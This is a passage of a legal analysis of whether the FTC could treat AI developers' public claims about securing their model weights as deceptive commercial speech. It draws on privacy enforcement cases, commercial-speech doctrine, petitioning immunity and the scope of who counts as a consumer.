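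The FTC has brought similar charges over promises that refer to industry programmes. Microsoft's Passport privacy policy mentioned TRUSTe, a private programme that let websites display a privacy seal, and told users they could expect to learn what personal information the site collected. The FTC cited that passage when it alleged that Passport had secretly kept a record of the sites people signed in to.

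In August 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million over charges that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about advertising cookies, which track people between websites. One charge concerned the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry body whose code requires members to disclose how they collect and use data. Google had told users that it followed the code, but the FTC alleged that it had violated the code by failing to disclose what it was doing in Safari. The FTC could obtain a civil penalty because the charge rested on an earlier consent order, which barred Google from misrepresenting its compliance with privacy programmes.

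The White House and Seoul commitments partly match this pattern because the companies made a voluntary pledge to an outside body. But neither set of commitments contains a warning that the FTC can enforce it, and whether a pledge reached customers depends on what each developer later told them. Their content is also harder to enforce because the White House signatories mostly promised to make an effort, whereas Privacy Shield required members to take reasonable security measures.

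### Statements to officials, journalists and investors

None of the complaints discussed so far rests on testimony to Congress, a submission on government policy or a document written for investors. But these are only a few of many cases, so the absence of such statements is weak evidence about what the FTC could do.

The closest thing to a charge based on a statement to government is in *United States of America v. Twitter, Inc* (2022), which the U.S. Department of Justice filed after a referral from the FTC. Twitter had asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to keep their accounts secure, and more than 140 million users provided them, but Twitter also used them to target advertising. One charge was that Twitter had falsely represented that it complied with Privacy Shield, which bars companies from using data in ways incompatible with the reason they collected it. The complaint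 cites Twitter's certification to the Commerce Department as evidence that it made this representation. Unlike the GoDaddy complaint, it does not quote a sentence about Privacy Shield from the company's own privacy policy.

This suggests that a statement made to a government department can be enough, but the example has limits. The Commerce Department listed certified companies on a public website, as the complaint notes, so users could see that Twitter had joined. The programme existed to protect the people whose data companies held. Twitter settled for $150 million, so no court decided whether the certification alone was a representation to consumers. Most of the other charges concerned what Twitter had told users on its own screens, and the government might not have sued over the certification alone.

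Statements to the press are easier to treat as consumer representations when they promote a product. Schein's interview with a dental magazine is one example. Another is a press release about AiCloud, a feature of ASUS routers, which the FTC included as an exhibit to its 2016 complaint against ASUS. The company was using the release to reach buyers, even if journalists may have read it first.

Testimony about weight security would be harder for the FTC to use. The agency would have to show that the statement reached customers as well as senators, perhaps because the developer posted the transcript on its website or its sales staff sent it to buyers. If the developer had made the same claim on a web page for customers, an investigator would probably rely on that page and use the testimony as supporting evidence of what the company meant.

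### Documents that the law requires

The FTC has not accepted the argument that a privacy notice a company had to publish is a legal filing and promises nothing to its customers. A company might make the same argument about other documents it had to publish.

A 1999 federal law requires lenders and other financial firms to give customers a privacy notice describing how the firm protects their information. In 2006 the FTC brought a case against Nations Title Agency, a property-services company whose customers' home-loan applications had been found in an open dumpster. The company's privacy policy had promised physical, electronic and procedural safeguards. The FTC charged it with breaking the privacy and security rules for financial firms and, separately, with deceiving its customers.

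The Passport complaint contains another likely example. Federal rules require many online services that collect information from young children to post a privacy notice. In its notice for Kids Passport, the children's version of the service, and on other pages, Microsoft told parents they could control what information their children shared. The FTC alleged that a child could change some of the information and settings after a parent had set up the account. It charged the claim of parental control as a deceptive practice under Section 5, without alleging a breach of the children's privacy law.

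The reasoning in both cases is that the law requires a company to address a subject, but the company decides what to say about it. A false statement misleads customers whether or not the company wanted to publish the document.

That much also applies to safety frameworks. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights, but it does not dictate what they say about it. If a developer falsely wrote in its framework that no single engineer could copy the weights, it would have chosen to make that claim.

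The comparison is weaker in terms of audience. A lender gives its privacy notice to the customer whose information it holds, because the law intends that customer to know how the lender treats that information. California's Act is about catastrophic risk, and the framework is meant to inform regulators and the public at large rather than customers in particular. The Act also bans materially false statements about whether a developer follows its framework. That ban does not prevent an FTC case, but the state's attorney general can enforce it without proving that the framework affected anyone's purchase.

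A developer probably could not escape Section 5 merely by showing that a statute required it to publish its framework. The FTC would still have to connect the framework to customers, which is usually easier to do for a privacy notice.

### The 2024 guidance for AI companies

FTC staff applied these ideas to AI developers in a blog post, which Mintz's *FTC Warns AI Companies to Honor Privacy and Confidentiality Commitments* (2024) dates to 9 January 2024. The post was about "model-as-a-service" companies, which train models and sell access to them. This is the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic. FTC staff wrote that such companies must keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", and gave promotional materials, terms of service and online marketplaces as examples. They counted businesses among the users.

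In that sentence, the staff were writing about commitments to customers, wherever a company makes them. It does not automatically cover every pledge about weights in safety frameworks and government announcements. A promise to the White House becomes a commitment to customers only if the company also makes it to them in some way. All the staff's examples, such as a company that secretly trains its models on confidential documents, also concern customers' data.

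The staff also warned companies about omissions. This warning again concerned data collection, but it might also apply to a developer that advertised its security in detail without disclosing a known theft of its weights.

The FTC issued a second piece of guidance in February 2024. Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024) quotes FTC officials as writing that a business that collects data under one set of privacy commitments cannot then "unilaterally renege on those commitments." This argument applies less well to developers that have loosened their security pledges, as Anthropic did when it narrowed its standard on insiders in May 2025. Customers cannot take back data they have already handed over, so a company that changes the rules is exploiting a decision they can't reverse. A customer who dislikes a weaker pledge about weights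 can usually cancel the subscription, although one locked into a long contract might have a better complaint.

The guidance has limited force. FTC staff published it as a blog post under Ferguson's predecessor, Lina Khan, and staff blog posts do not bind the Commission or a court.

### Customers' data and the developer's own secret

The promises in these cases mostly covered the security of customers' own data and devices, or of information that customers held about other people. A model's weights belong to the developer, so a customer may not care how well the developer protects them.

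D-Link's case comes closest to one about weight security. Among the failures the FTC listed was the loss of a private key, a secret code that D-Link used to sign its software so that browsers and operating systems would recognise it as genuine. The key belonged to D-Link, as weights belong to a developer, and it was on a public website for about six months. But the FTC could easily explain why the loss mattered to customers, because anyone who found the key could use it to sign malicious software, which a customer might install while trying to download a D-Link update. Stolen weights do not give a thief a comparably direct way into customers' computers.

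In its Zoom complaint, the FTC alleged that the security of customers' calls depended partly on Zoom's internal network, because an intruder there could reach the company's administrative controls and, through them, users' personal information. The FTC could make a similar argument about a developer's weights, because an intruder who can copy them might also be able to reach customers' prompts and files. OpenAI's description of a single security programme for weights and customer data would support that argument, because a false statement about one could mislead customers about the other. The argument would be much harder to make against a developer that kept the weights and customer data on separate systems with separate defences.

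## When a company statement is commercial speech the FTC can police

The FTC can act against a false statement only if it is commercial speech, which roughly means speech that helps to sell something. This limit comes from the First Amendment, which protects some false statements in public debate because people would say less if the government could penalise every mistake. Advertising gets weaker protection because sellers can check claims about their own products more easily than anyone else can, and because they need to advertise, so the threat of a penalty is unlikely to silence them. Misleading commercial speech gets no protection, as the FTC explained in its 2013 decision against the juice company POM Wonderful.

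A router brochure is plainly commercial speech, but weight-security statements are harder to classify because developers make many of them in policy documents and testimony, which do not obviously promote a product.

The FTC can police an advertisement even when a company disguises it as something else. The FTC's *In the Matter of JS&A Group, Inc., et al* (1989) concerned a television programme called "Consumer Challenge", in which supposed investigative reporters examined BluBlocker sunglasses. According to the complaint, the company that sold the sunglasses was responsible for the programme, which also told viewers how to order a pair. A statement is much harder to classify when a company makes it in a real public debate that also affects its sales.

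### The Bolger decision

The Supreme Court dealt with such a mixture in *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products Corp.* (1983). Youngs, which made Trojan condoms, wanted to mail flyers and pamphlets to the public, but the Postal Service told it that a federal statute banned unsolicited advertisements for contraceptives. One eight-page pamphlet, "Plain Talk about Venereal Disease", discussed the disease at length and identified Youngs only at the bottom of the last page.

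The Court held that even the pamphlets were commercial speech because Youngs conceded that they were advertisements, they referred to a specific product, and Youngs had an economic motive for mailing them. None of these facts was enough alone, but the Court did not say that all three are always required. It added that companies should not be able to shield false product information from regulation by mentioning public issues. Youngs still won because truthful commercial speech keeps substantial protection and the government could not justify the ban.

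The Court distinguished this kind of speech from a company's direct comments on public issues, which get full protection. In 1980, it gave that protection to a leaflet praising nuclear power that Consolidated Edison, a New York utility, had enclosed with its bills. The leaflet addressed customers as citizens with opinions about energy. On the same day, the Court ruled on advertisements by another utility, Central Hudson, that encouraged customers to use more electricity. It treated these as commercial speech, even though energy was a political issue at the time.

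### The Reynolds case

The FTC developed its own version of the test in a dispute with the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2015) names the factors from that case as the ones the Commission traditionally considers.

Between March and June 1985, Reynolds ran a text-only advertisement called "Of cigarettes and science" in leading newspapers and magazines (Wilkinson, Hausknecht and Prough, *Reader Categorization of a Controversial Communication*, 1995). It began like a short essay on how scientists test theories, then described MR FIT, a government-funded trial of more than 12,000 men at high risk of heart disease. Half the men received treatment that reduced their smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol, and the other half received no special care. After ten years, the two groups had about the same number of deaths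 from heart disease. Reynolds said this did not prove that smoking was harmless, but called the view that smoking causes heart disease an opinion rather than a scientific fact.

The FTC's June 1986 complaint, reprinted in its *In the Matter of R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company* (1990), alleged that Reynolds had misrepresented the trial as a test of whether smoking causes heart disease. It also alleged that Reynolds had left out an important result, that the men who quit smoking had a significantly lower rate of death from heart disease than those who continued.

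Reynolds asked the administrative law judge, Montgomery Hyun, to dismiss the case because the advertisement expressed an opinion on a public issue. That August, Hyun agreed. The advertisement named no brand or price, did not praise cigarettes and did not tell readers where to buy them, so he considered it an editorial, which the First Amendment would fully protect even if it was inaccurate.

In March 1988 the Commission reversed that decision by four votes to one. It agreed with Reynolds that it had no jurisdiction unless the advertisement was commercial speech, but it found that Hyun had dismissed the case too early. Drawing on *Bolger* and other decisions, the FTC said it would consider:

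- whether the message promotes demand for a product or service
- whether it refers to a specific product, by brand or more generally
- whether it describes attributes of the product, such as its price, quality or effects on health
- how the company published it, for example in paid advertising space
- whether the company had an economic motive for publishing it

If the complaint's allegations were true, the advertisement had several of these features, because a cigarette seller had paid to publish a message about the health effects of cigarettes. But the Commission said it was too early to decide which features mattered most, and it sent the case back for more evidence. It suggested finding out whether Reynolds had aimed the advertisement at consumers or legislators, whether the advertisement had run on opinion pages, and whether Reynolds had tested the text on focus groups. The FTC's lawyers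 would have to prove that the speech was commercial before they could win on deception.

Chairman Daniel Oliver dissented. He argued that a company loses full protection if it adds a gratuitous reference to a public issue to a sales message, but not if its commercial message and its comment on the issue cannot be separated. In his view, Reynolds could not discuss the evidence on smoking without discussing a property of its own product. Oliver also argued that the usual reasons for regulating advertising did not apply. Reynolds had not run the trial, so others could check its claims as easily as it could. Its speech was also easy to silence, since it had ended its whole series of similar advertisements once the FTC began the proceeding.

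Reynolds agreed in October 1989 to settle before trial, and the order became final in May 1990. The company admitted no violation but agreed not to misrepresent MR FIT or other studies it cited on smoking and health. The order applied only to advertising or promotion "that constitutes commercial speech", and it left open whether Reynolds's ad met that description. Commissioner Mary Azcuenaga, who dissented, called the order "unusually and conspicuously weak" and warned that advertisers would learn they could shade the truth in an editorial format.

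In its 1988 Reynolds opinion, the FTC told the judge what to consider, but the case settled before the judge could apply that guidance. Some later accounts make the result sound more definite. The FTC itself wrote in its POM decision that it had held the Reynolds advertisement to be deceptive commercial speech. Mervis, in *FTC Action Requires Firms To Report Research Fairly In Ads*, reported that the settlement reaffirmed the agency's right to regulate such advertisements.

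Readers also disagreed about how to classify the advertisement. Wilkinson and colleagues showed people a newspaper section that contained it and asked them indirectly whether each item was an editorial or an advertisement. Most thought the Reynolds piece was an advertisement, partly because it carried the company's name, but more than a quarter took it for an editorial. The legal test does not depend on a reader survey, but the result suggests that not every reader can tell from a company's name alone that a document is meant to sell something.

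### Eggs, pomegranate juice and running shoes

The egg industry formed a trade association, the National Commission on Egg Nutrition, as concern about cholesterol was reducing sales. The association claimed in newspaper advertisements that there was no scientific evidence that eating eggs increased the risk of heart disease. After the FTC ordered it to stop, the association argued in court that it was taking part in a public controversy, so the FTC should have to prove that the claim was deliberately or recklessly false.

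In *National Commission on Egg Nutrition v. Federal Trade Commission* (1978), Judge Tone, writing for a federal appeals court, rejected that argument. He held that false claims that a product is harmless are commercial speech if the speaker makes them to persuade people to buy it, however important the topic. But the court narrowed the part of the FTC's order that would have made the association present its opponents' view whenever it discussed eggs and heart disease. Usually, the association would only have to disclose that experts disagreed.

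A developer that assured buyers nobody could steal its model would be making a similar safety claim. If the claim were false, the FTC could order the developer to stop making it, but the egg case suggests the agency could not make the developer argue against its own position every time it discussed AI risk.

The POM Wonderful case was mainly about advertisements for pomegranate juice, but the FTC's lawyers also challenged four media interviews. In one, co-owner Lynda Resnick told *Newsweek* that the juice was "40 percent as effective as Viagra", according to Citeline's *POM Wonderful Says Interviews Fall Outside FTC Advertising Scope*. The administrative law judge found that the interviews were not advertisements and did not consider whether Resnick's claims were deceptive.

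The Commission did not adopt that reasoning. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2013) explains that the FTC's power covers deceptive commercial speech in general, so an unpaid interview could qualify. But the Commission did not know who had arranged the interviews, whether POM had paid for them or agreed the content in advance, or how much the interviewers had controlled the conversation. It had already found many deceptive advertisements, so it chose not to base liability on the interviews. The D.C. Circuit upheld most of the Commission's order in *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC* (2015). The FTC could therefore still bring an action over an interview, but it would have to show how the interview came about. If a chief executive made a false claim about weight security on a podcast, the agency would want to know whether the company's marketing team had arranged the appearance to promote a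 new model.

In these cases, the companies described a product's effects on its users. *Kasky v. Nike* concerned statements about how a company ran its business, which makes it closer to a case about weight security. After unfavourable news reports about conditions in the Asian factories that made its shoes, Nike publicly defended its labour practices. Marc Kasky, a Californian, sued under the state's false-advertising and unfair-competition laws, alleging that the statements were false. A state appeals court ruled that they were part of a public debate and therefore not commercial speech.

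In May 2002 the California Supreme Court reversed that ruling by four votes to three, according to FIRE's *Nike, Inc., et al. v. Marc Kasky*. Justice Kennard's majority opinion in *Kasky v. Nike, Inc* (2002) considered the speaker, the intended audience and the content of the message. Under that test, according to Proskauer's *Kasky v. Nike, Inc* (2003), Nike was a commercial speaker addressing a commercial audience, and it had made factual claims about its own operations to sell its products.

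*Kasky* would be a useful analogy for the FTC, but it does not bind the agency or federal courts. *Commercial Speech and the First Amendment in the 21st Century* (2008) describes the *Kasky* test as "limited-purpose" and a departure from *Bolger*. A commentary from the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal group, called the decision the most extreme example of confusion in this area of law. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the question, as the Cato Institute recounts. The California court had ruled only that Kasky's lawsuit could proceed, not that Nike had said anything false.

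### Launch announcements, safety reports and essays

A launch announcement is the easiest of a developer's documents to classify as commercial speech, because it describes what a named model can do and often gives its price. If it also included a claim that the company had protected the model's weights from criminal groups, the FTC could treat that claim as part of the sales message. The company need not have bought advertising space, since paid publication is only one factor in deciding whether speech is commercial.

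Developers often publish a safety report, sometimes called a system card, with a new model. It describes tests of the model's abilities and risks, and may cover the safeguards the company has applied. The report concerns a specific product, but much of it may read like research, and the company might have published it mainly for other researchers and regulators. A false security claim in the report would look more commercial if the launch page linked to the report as a reason to trust the model. If the company published the report separately and never used it in sales, its lawyers could argue that it was part of a scientific and public discussion.

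A chief executive's essay is much harder for the FTC to reach. An executive who argues that governments should help protect AI models from foreign spies is commenting on a public issue, as Consolidated Edison did in its leaflet on nuclear power. The argument doesn't become commercial speech just because the policy would help the company. But the essay may contain a factual claim, such as "our model weights are encrypted and no single employee can copy them". The FTC could try to treat that claim on its own as commercial speech, particularly if the marketing department helped write the essay or sent it to potential customers.

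### The argument over safety frameworks

A safety framework's opinions about how the whole industry should behave are likely to receive full protection. For example, when Anthropic recommends RAND level 4 security for developers of certain models, it takes a position on policy. The dispute would be over Anthropic's promise to maintain its ASL-3 protections, or OpenAI's statement that it encrypts its weights.

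The FTC could argue that such statements meet even the test in Oliver's dissent. A company can describe its encryption without discussing how governments should regulate AI, so the factual claim and the policy argument are easy to separate. Oliver also thought it important that outsiders could check the facts of the MR FIT trial, whereas they usually cannot check how a developer stores its weights. This makes false claims about weight storage especially hard to expose through public debate.

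The agency would also point out that the framework concerns models the company sells, and that a reputation for safety can attract business customers. It could cite *Kasky* for the idea that factual claims about a company's own operations can be commercial speech even when they answer public criticism. It could add that the threat of liability would not silence developers completely, because California requires large ones to publish a framework.

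A developer would answer that a framework is not meant to sell anything. It is written mainly for regulators and people worried about catastrophic risks, and a business choosing a model may never read it. In *Reynolds*, the Commission asked whether the speech affected, or was meant to affect, purchasing decisions. The health effects of cigarettes and eggs matter directly to the people who buy them, but the theft of model weights mostly threatens other people. The closest case involving concerns beyond the buyer's own interests is *Kasky*, which applied California law.

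The developer would also argue that an economic motive alone cannot make a statement commercial speech, because nearly everything a company publishes may help its business. Consolidated Edison stood to gain from public support for nuclear power, but its leaflet still received full protection. Liability could also make frameworks less useful, because a company might replace specific statements that create legal risk with a vague assurance that it takes security seriously.

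The developer's argument seems somewhat stronger for a framework that the company publishes on a policy page and never uses in sales. The federal decisions give the FTC little direct support for treating such a document as commercial. But the evidence could easily change the answer. Under Reynolds, an investigator could look for drafts edited by the marketing team, customer research on how to describe the company's security, or emails in which sales staff sent the framework to buyers. A company that used its security claims to win contracts would struggle to argue that they were only a contribution to public debate.

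### Whether the FTC can reach testimony and policy submissions

The FTC could police testimony to Congress and submissions to federal agencies only if two conditions hold. The right to petition the government must not protect the speaker from liability, and a statement made to legislators or officials must count as a representation to consumers.

The protection for petitioning comes from antitrust law. In the 1950s, a group of railroads hired a publicity firm to campaign against long-distance truckers and the laws that favoured them. The firm circulated material that appeared to come from independent groups. The truckers sued under the Sherman Act. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the Act did not apply to a campaign to influence legislation, even if the railroads wanted to harm their competitors and used deceptive methods.

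In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Court applied the same principle to lobbying executive officials. This protection is known as the Noerr-Pennington doctrine. Courts have since applied it outside antitrust because the First Amendment protects the right to petition. But in 1972 the Supreme Court said that misrepresentations the law tolerates in politics do not have the same immunity in judicial or similar proceedings, where decision-makers depend more on accurate facts.

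The FTC relied on that distinction in its case against Unocal, an oil company. According to the complaint, Unocal told California's air-quality regulator around 1990 that its research on cleaner gasoline was non-proprietary, while it was seeking patents based on that research. The regulator adopted rules that overlapped with the patents, and Unocal later sought royalties from other companies that made gasoline to meet them.

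An administrative law judge dismissed most of the FTC's case because he considered Unocal's statements protected petitioning. The Commission reversed him in 2004, holding that protection for petitioning does not cover every misrepresentation to a regulator, especially one that is deliberate, verifiably false, and central to the regulator's decision. Protection also depended on how much the regulator had to rely on the company for the facts and how much political discretion the regulator had. Unocal settled in 2005 and agreed to stop enforcing the patents, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

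The FTC brought Unocal under Section 5's ban on unfair methods of competition, which is separate from its ban on deceptive practices. The regulator had allegedly relied on Unocal's false statements, and the FTC was concerned that Unocal would gain power over the gasoline market and raise prices. The FTC did not need to show that drivers had heard the statements.

Unocal matters most to a developer when a regulator relies on detailed information from the company. If an agency based security requirements on a developer's false account of how it protected its weights, and those requirements shut out competitors, the FTC might be able to argue that petitioning immunity did not apply. It would still have to prove harm to competition. Anthropic's 2025 submission on the national AI action plan was further from that situation, because the officials who received it had wide discretion over what to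 do.

*United States v. Philip Morris*, decided by the D.C. Circuit in 2009, supports a broader exception for deliberate lies. The federal government had sued major cigarette companies under RICO, an organised crime statute that also allows civil cases. A trial judge found that the companies had spent decades deceiving the public about the dangers of smoking. On appeal, the companies argued that the First Amendment and the Noerr-Pennington doctrine protected some of their statements. The appeals court held that neither protects deliberate fraud.

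*Philip Morris* was not about Section 5 either, and it depended on proof that the companies intended to deceive. To use it to overcome a petitioning defence, the FTC would probably need evidence that the executive knew the testimony was false, which an ordinary deception case does not require. Even that evidence might not be enough, because the Supreme Court protected a deceptive campaign to influence legislation in *Noerr*, and it is unclear how far a lower court's exception for fraud extends to ordinary lobbying.

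Even without immunity, the FTC would still have to show deception of consumers. A senator at a hearing is usually deciding what law to support, not which AI model to buy. If a developer falsely told the senator that its weights were secure, the statement could distort an important public decision without being likely to affect a purchase. (Governments also buy AI models, but a false statement to a purchasing department would be a different case.)

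In Reynolds, the Commission recognised this difference when it suggested asking whether the company had aimed its advertisement at consumers or legislators. Customers may watch congressional hearings, which are often public, but that does not automatically make testimony marketing. The FTC would have a better argument if the developer used the hearing to promote its products, for example by telling senators that businesses should choose its model because rivals had weaker security.

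### Repeating testimony in marketing

A developer can turn testimony into a commercial claim by repeating it to customers. Suppose its chief executive tells a Senate committee that no employee acting alone can copy the company's model weights. The company later quotes that testimony on a web page for business customers, under a heading about why they should trust its models. The testimony may still be protected petitioning, but the web page is a separate statement with a different audience and purpose, so the FTC could challenge it without challenging the testimony.

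Quoting an official source would not stop a company's statement from being commercial speech. The egg association quoted scientists and popular writers, and the FTC found that the quotations did not change the commercial character of its publications. Similarly, a developer could not defend a false sales claim by saying that it had quoted a Senate transcript accurately.

Quoting an executive's testimony briefly in a sales presentation would look much more promotional than linking to the full transcript in an archive of policy documents. Testimony that was true in 2023 could also be false by 2026 because the company had changed its security. If the company was still using the quotation to attract customers, the FTC could judge the claim against the company's current practices.

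### The federal false-statements statute

A different law, 18 U.S.C. § 1001, prohibits knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. The crime is usually punishable by up to five years in prison. The Justice Department prosecutes these cases and doesn't need to show that the statement was commercial or that a consumer relied on it. A statement is material if it is capable of influencing an official decision, so a lie about weight security could qualify if it might affect how an agency regulated AI.

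The statute covers less in Congress than in the executive branch. In Congress, it applies to certain administrative matters, documents that the law requires people to submit, and investigations and reviews that committees carry out under their authority. A false statement in a committee's investigation of AI security could therefore be covered, while one made in ordinary lobbying for a bill might not be. A witness who makes a false statement under oath may also be committing the separate crime of perjury.

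The false-statements statute would not cover an honest mistake, and it would cover a broken promise only if the company did not intend to keep the promise when it made it. If a chief executive sincerely but wrongly told senators that the company's weights were secure, the statement would probably not violate that statute. It would probably not violate Section 5's ban on deception either, because it was not aimed at consumers.

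## Whose reliance the FTC Act protects

Section 5's ban on deceptive practices does not mention consumers. The FTC and the courts added them to the test for deception. A developer's claim about its weights can reach rival companies, reporters and people who have never used an AI model, most of whom do not count as consumers. None of them can sue under Section 5, because only the FTC can enforce it.

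### From competitors to consumers

When Congress created the FTC in 1914, it gave the agency power only over unfair methods of competition. The FTC tried to use that power against Raladam, which sold an obesity remedy made from animal thyroid and advertised it as safe. In *FTC v. Raladam* (1931), the Supreme Court accepted that the advertisements were dangerously misleading but set aside the FTC's order because the agency had not shown that they hurt or threatened any competitor.

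In 1938, Congress removed the need to show an injured rival by adding "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" to Section 5. Under the 1931 rule, a developer whose false security claim fooled thousands of subscribers could have escaped liability if no rival lost business. The amendment protected consumers as well as competitors, but it did not clearly protect people who deal with a company as neither customers nor rivals.

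### Subscribers and business customers

Someone who pays for ChatGPT or Claude at home is plainly a consumer. A false claim about weight security could affect whether that person subscribes, which company they choose and what they will type into the model. People who use a free version probably count too. The FTC brought its 2011 case against Twitter even though the service was free to users, and the Deception Statement covers a consumer's conduct regarding a product as well as the decision to buy it.

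Until 2008, it was less certain that the Act protected business customers. The leading case began with NorVergence, which sold phone and internet service to small businesses, religious organisations and other non-profits. According to the FTC, the company promised large savings from a device called the Matrix, a standard box that cost NorVergence at most about $1,300. Customers signed five-year rental agreements for the box, some for as much as $120,000, and NorVergence sold about 800 of these to a leasing company, IFC Credit. NorVergence then collapsed, and IFC kept demanding rent for boxes that were useless without the phone service. When the FTC sued, IFC argued that a consumer is a person who buys things for personal or household use, so these customers were not consumers.

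In *Federal Trade Commission v. IFC Credit Corp* (2008), both sides agreed that no court had decided whether a business could be a "consumer" under the FTC Act. Magistrate Judge Cole sided with the FTC and held that it could. He reasoned that Congress had defined "consumer" narrowly in other statutes, including one on product warranties, and could have done the same in the FTC Act. He also noted that several ordinary dictionaries defined the word broadly enough to include a business, and that the FTC had treated businesses as consumers in earlier cases, such as one against the pest-control company Orkin.

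The customers who signed the rental form counted as consumers even though it stated that they would not use the box for "personal, family or household purposes". A similar clause in a developer's business contract would therefore probably not deprive its customers of the Act's protection.

Part of the 2008 ruling is weaker now because Cole deferred to the FTC's reading of its own statute under the *Chevron* doctrine, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. A court would now have to decide for itself what "consumer" means. But the arguments from the Act's text and history do not depend on deference. Another federal court has since relied on the ruling to reject a similar argument from a company that collected debts from businesses. The FTC has also kept bringing cases involving business customers, and Mondaq's *The FTC Thinks B2B Customers Are Consumers* describes the agency's work on small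 business lending and payment processors.

The customers in IFC's case were small, so a developer might argue that a multinational bank with its own security department is different because it can protect itself by negotiating a contract. Section 5 does not distinguish customers by size, and Cole rejected the broader argument that businesses in general do not need the FTC's protection, treating it as a question for Congress. Still, the FTC would have a stronger case if it focused on small firms, which depend more on what a supplier tells them.

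A business could rely on a false weight-security claim when choosing a supplier or renewing a contract. The claim would matter more to a business deciding whether to let the developer train a custom version of the model on its confidential documents, because a thief who copied those weights might recover some of the text. Large customers often learn more about a supplier before they sign, but under the Deception Statement, a company that uses a deceptive claim to make first contact with a buyer may break the law even if the buyer later learns the truth.

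### Software developers who build on a model

A software company that builds its product on another company's model is also a business customer. It may spend months adapting its product to that model, so a choice based on a false claim could be expensive to reverse.

IFC's case leaves a small doubt about whether such companies are consumers. Cole quoted a dictionary that defines a consumer as especially someone who acquires goods for direct use "rather than for resale or use in production and manufacturing". A company that sells an AI legal assistant arguably uses the underlying model in production. But Cole did not adopt that definition, and most things a business buys go into producing something else. GoDaddy's customers used its hosting to run their own businesses, and the FTC still treated them as consumers.

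### Government buyers

No known court decision settles whether a government agency is a consumer under Section 5. Cole's reasoning would probably cover agencies, since they buy and use services much as companies do.

The FTC came close to the question in its 2024 case against Evolv, which sells AI-enabled security scanners. The FTC staff's *AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm* (2025) lists the case among those over deceptive AI claims. The students who walked through the scanners were the people at risk, but the settlement let certain schools that had bought the scanners cancel their contracts, and local governments run most American schools.

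A government agency may have more reason than most buyers to care about weight security. A foreign intelligence service that stole a copy of a model could study how it fails, then use what it learned against the agency's copy. A false claim about weight security could therefore affect whether the agency buys a model and whether it uses that model for sensitive work.

The federal government can use the False Claims Act against suppliers that lie to it, so it doesn't depend on Section 5. A contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss. The Justice Department has used the act against contractors that misrepresented their cybersecurity, so it would be a more natural agency than the FTC to pursue a developer that lied about the security of its weights to win a federal contract.

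### Claims aimed at security professionals

An audience's expertise can change what a claim means. The Deception Statement gives the example of a cure marketed to terminally ill people, who may be especially susceptible to exaggerated promises. It also cites a land sales case in which the FTC judged the seller's statements by the "sophistication and understanding" of the people who received them.

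Suppose a developer writes in a technical paper for corporate security chiefs that it encrypts its weights "at rest and in transit". A security professional knows that this covers stored files and files moving between machines, but not weights in use. An ordinary server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an intruder on that server might still be able to copy them. A subscriber who saw the same sentence on a sign-up page might think the weights were always encrypted, so the sentence could mislead the subscriber even if it was accurate to the professional.

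Expert knowledge can also make a false claim more deceptive. Most subscribers would learn nothing from a statement that a company meets RAND's security level 4. A professional who knows the scale would take it as a strong claim about defence against state hackers, but that knowledge would not help them check it. If the company had far weaker security, the statement would mislead only the experts, which could be enough to make it deceptive under the FTC Act if the company had aimed it at them.

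A document on a public website may reach both experts and ordinary subscribers. According to the Deception Statement, a seller is liable if a claim has more than one reasonable meaning and one of them is false. A developer that wrote a document for experts could argue that only an expert's reading counts, but that argument would be much weaker if the developer then promoted the document to ordinary subscribers.

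### Competitors

A rival that reads a false security claim is not a consumer unless it also buys access to the model. The claim might still mislead it about how much security is normal in the industry. A company that ties its own security to what other developers do, as Google DeepMind has said it might, could then spend too much or too little on guarding its weights, but that decision is not a choice of product.

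More often, a rival is harmed by losing sales. The FTC can still protect competitors through the older ban on unfair methods of competition. A rival can also sue for false advertising under the federal Lanham Act if the claim appeared in advertising or promotion and the rival lost business because of it. The rival would know what good weight security involves, but it would have to sue before it could see the other company's records.

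### Journalists, evaluators and resellers

Journalists and evaluators such as METR are not usually choosing a product when they report a developer's security claim or include it in an assessment. Section 5 could still apply if the claim reached buyers through them.

In *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922), the Supreme Court considered a deceptive claim that reached consumers through retailers. Winsted supplied shops with underwear in boxes with labels such as "Natural Wool", although some of it contained very little wool. The shopkeepers generally understood the labels, but many of their customers did not. The Court upheld the FTC's order against Winsted, reasoning that a company does wrong when it gives someone else the means to deceive.

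Cloud companies that sell access to other developers' models are in much the same position as those shopkeepers. If a developer supplied a false description of its own security for a cloud company's product page, the developer could not defend itself by showing that the cloud company knew the truth, because the buyers who read the page would still be consumers.

Unlike a shopkeeper, a journalist decides what to publish and may challenge the claim, so the FTC would find it harder to treat a news report as the developer's own representation, as it did with POM Wonderful's interviews. An evaluator's report is a stronger candidate if the developer wrote the security passage or if its sales staff send the report to buyers. The evaluator's files might show which of these happened. In October 2026, Curi reported that the FTC planned to send investigative demands to third-party AI organisations as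 well as to the developers.

### People who buy nothing

Suppose a nurse reads and believes that a developer has protected its weights from criminal gangs. The claim is false, and a gang later uses a stolen copy of the model to shut down the computers at the nurse's hospital. The nurse suffers from the theft that the claim concealed, but the claim didn't affect anything the nurse bought or used. Knowing the truth might have led someone to write to a senator or support stricter regulation, but those are political choices, and the Deception Statement concerns choices about products.

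The courts have also described deception in terms of buyers and potential buyers. Drawing on earlier appeals court decisions, Cole described a deceptive representation as one a company makes to induce consumers to buy something, and treated a consumer's reasonable reliance as part of the test. The judge in the D-Link case was less demanding about reliance, but the relevant readers were still people who might buy a router or camera.

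The FTC could try to show that a pledge addressed to the general public helps a developer make sales. A developer known for guarding dangerous technology may find it easier to win over cautious employers, schools and hospitals. If the developer found in its own research that public trust brought in customers, the pledge would work as a kind of indirect advertising, and the developer might even have published it for that reason.

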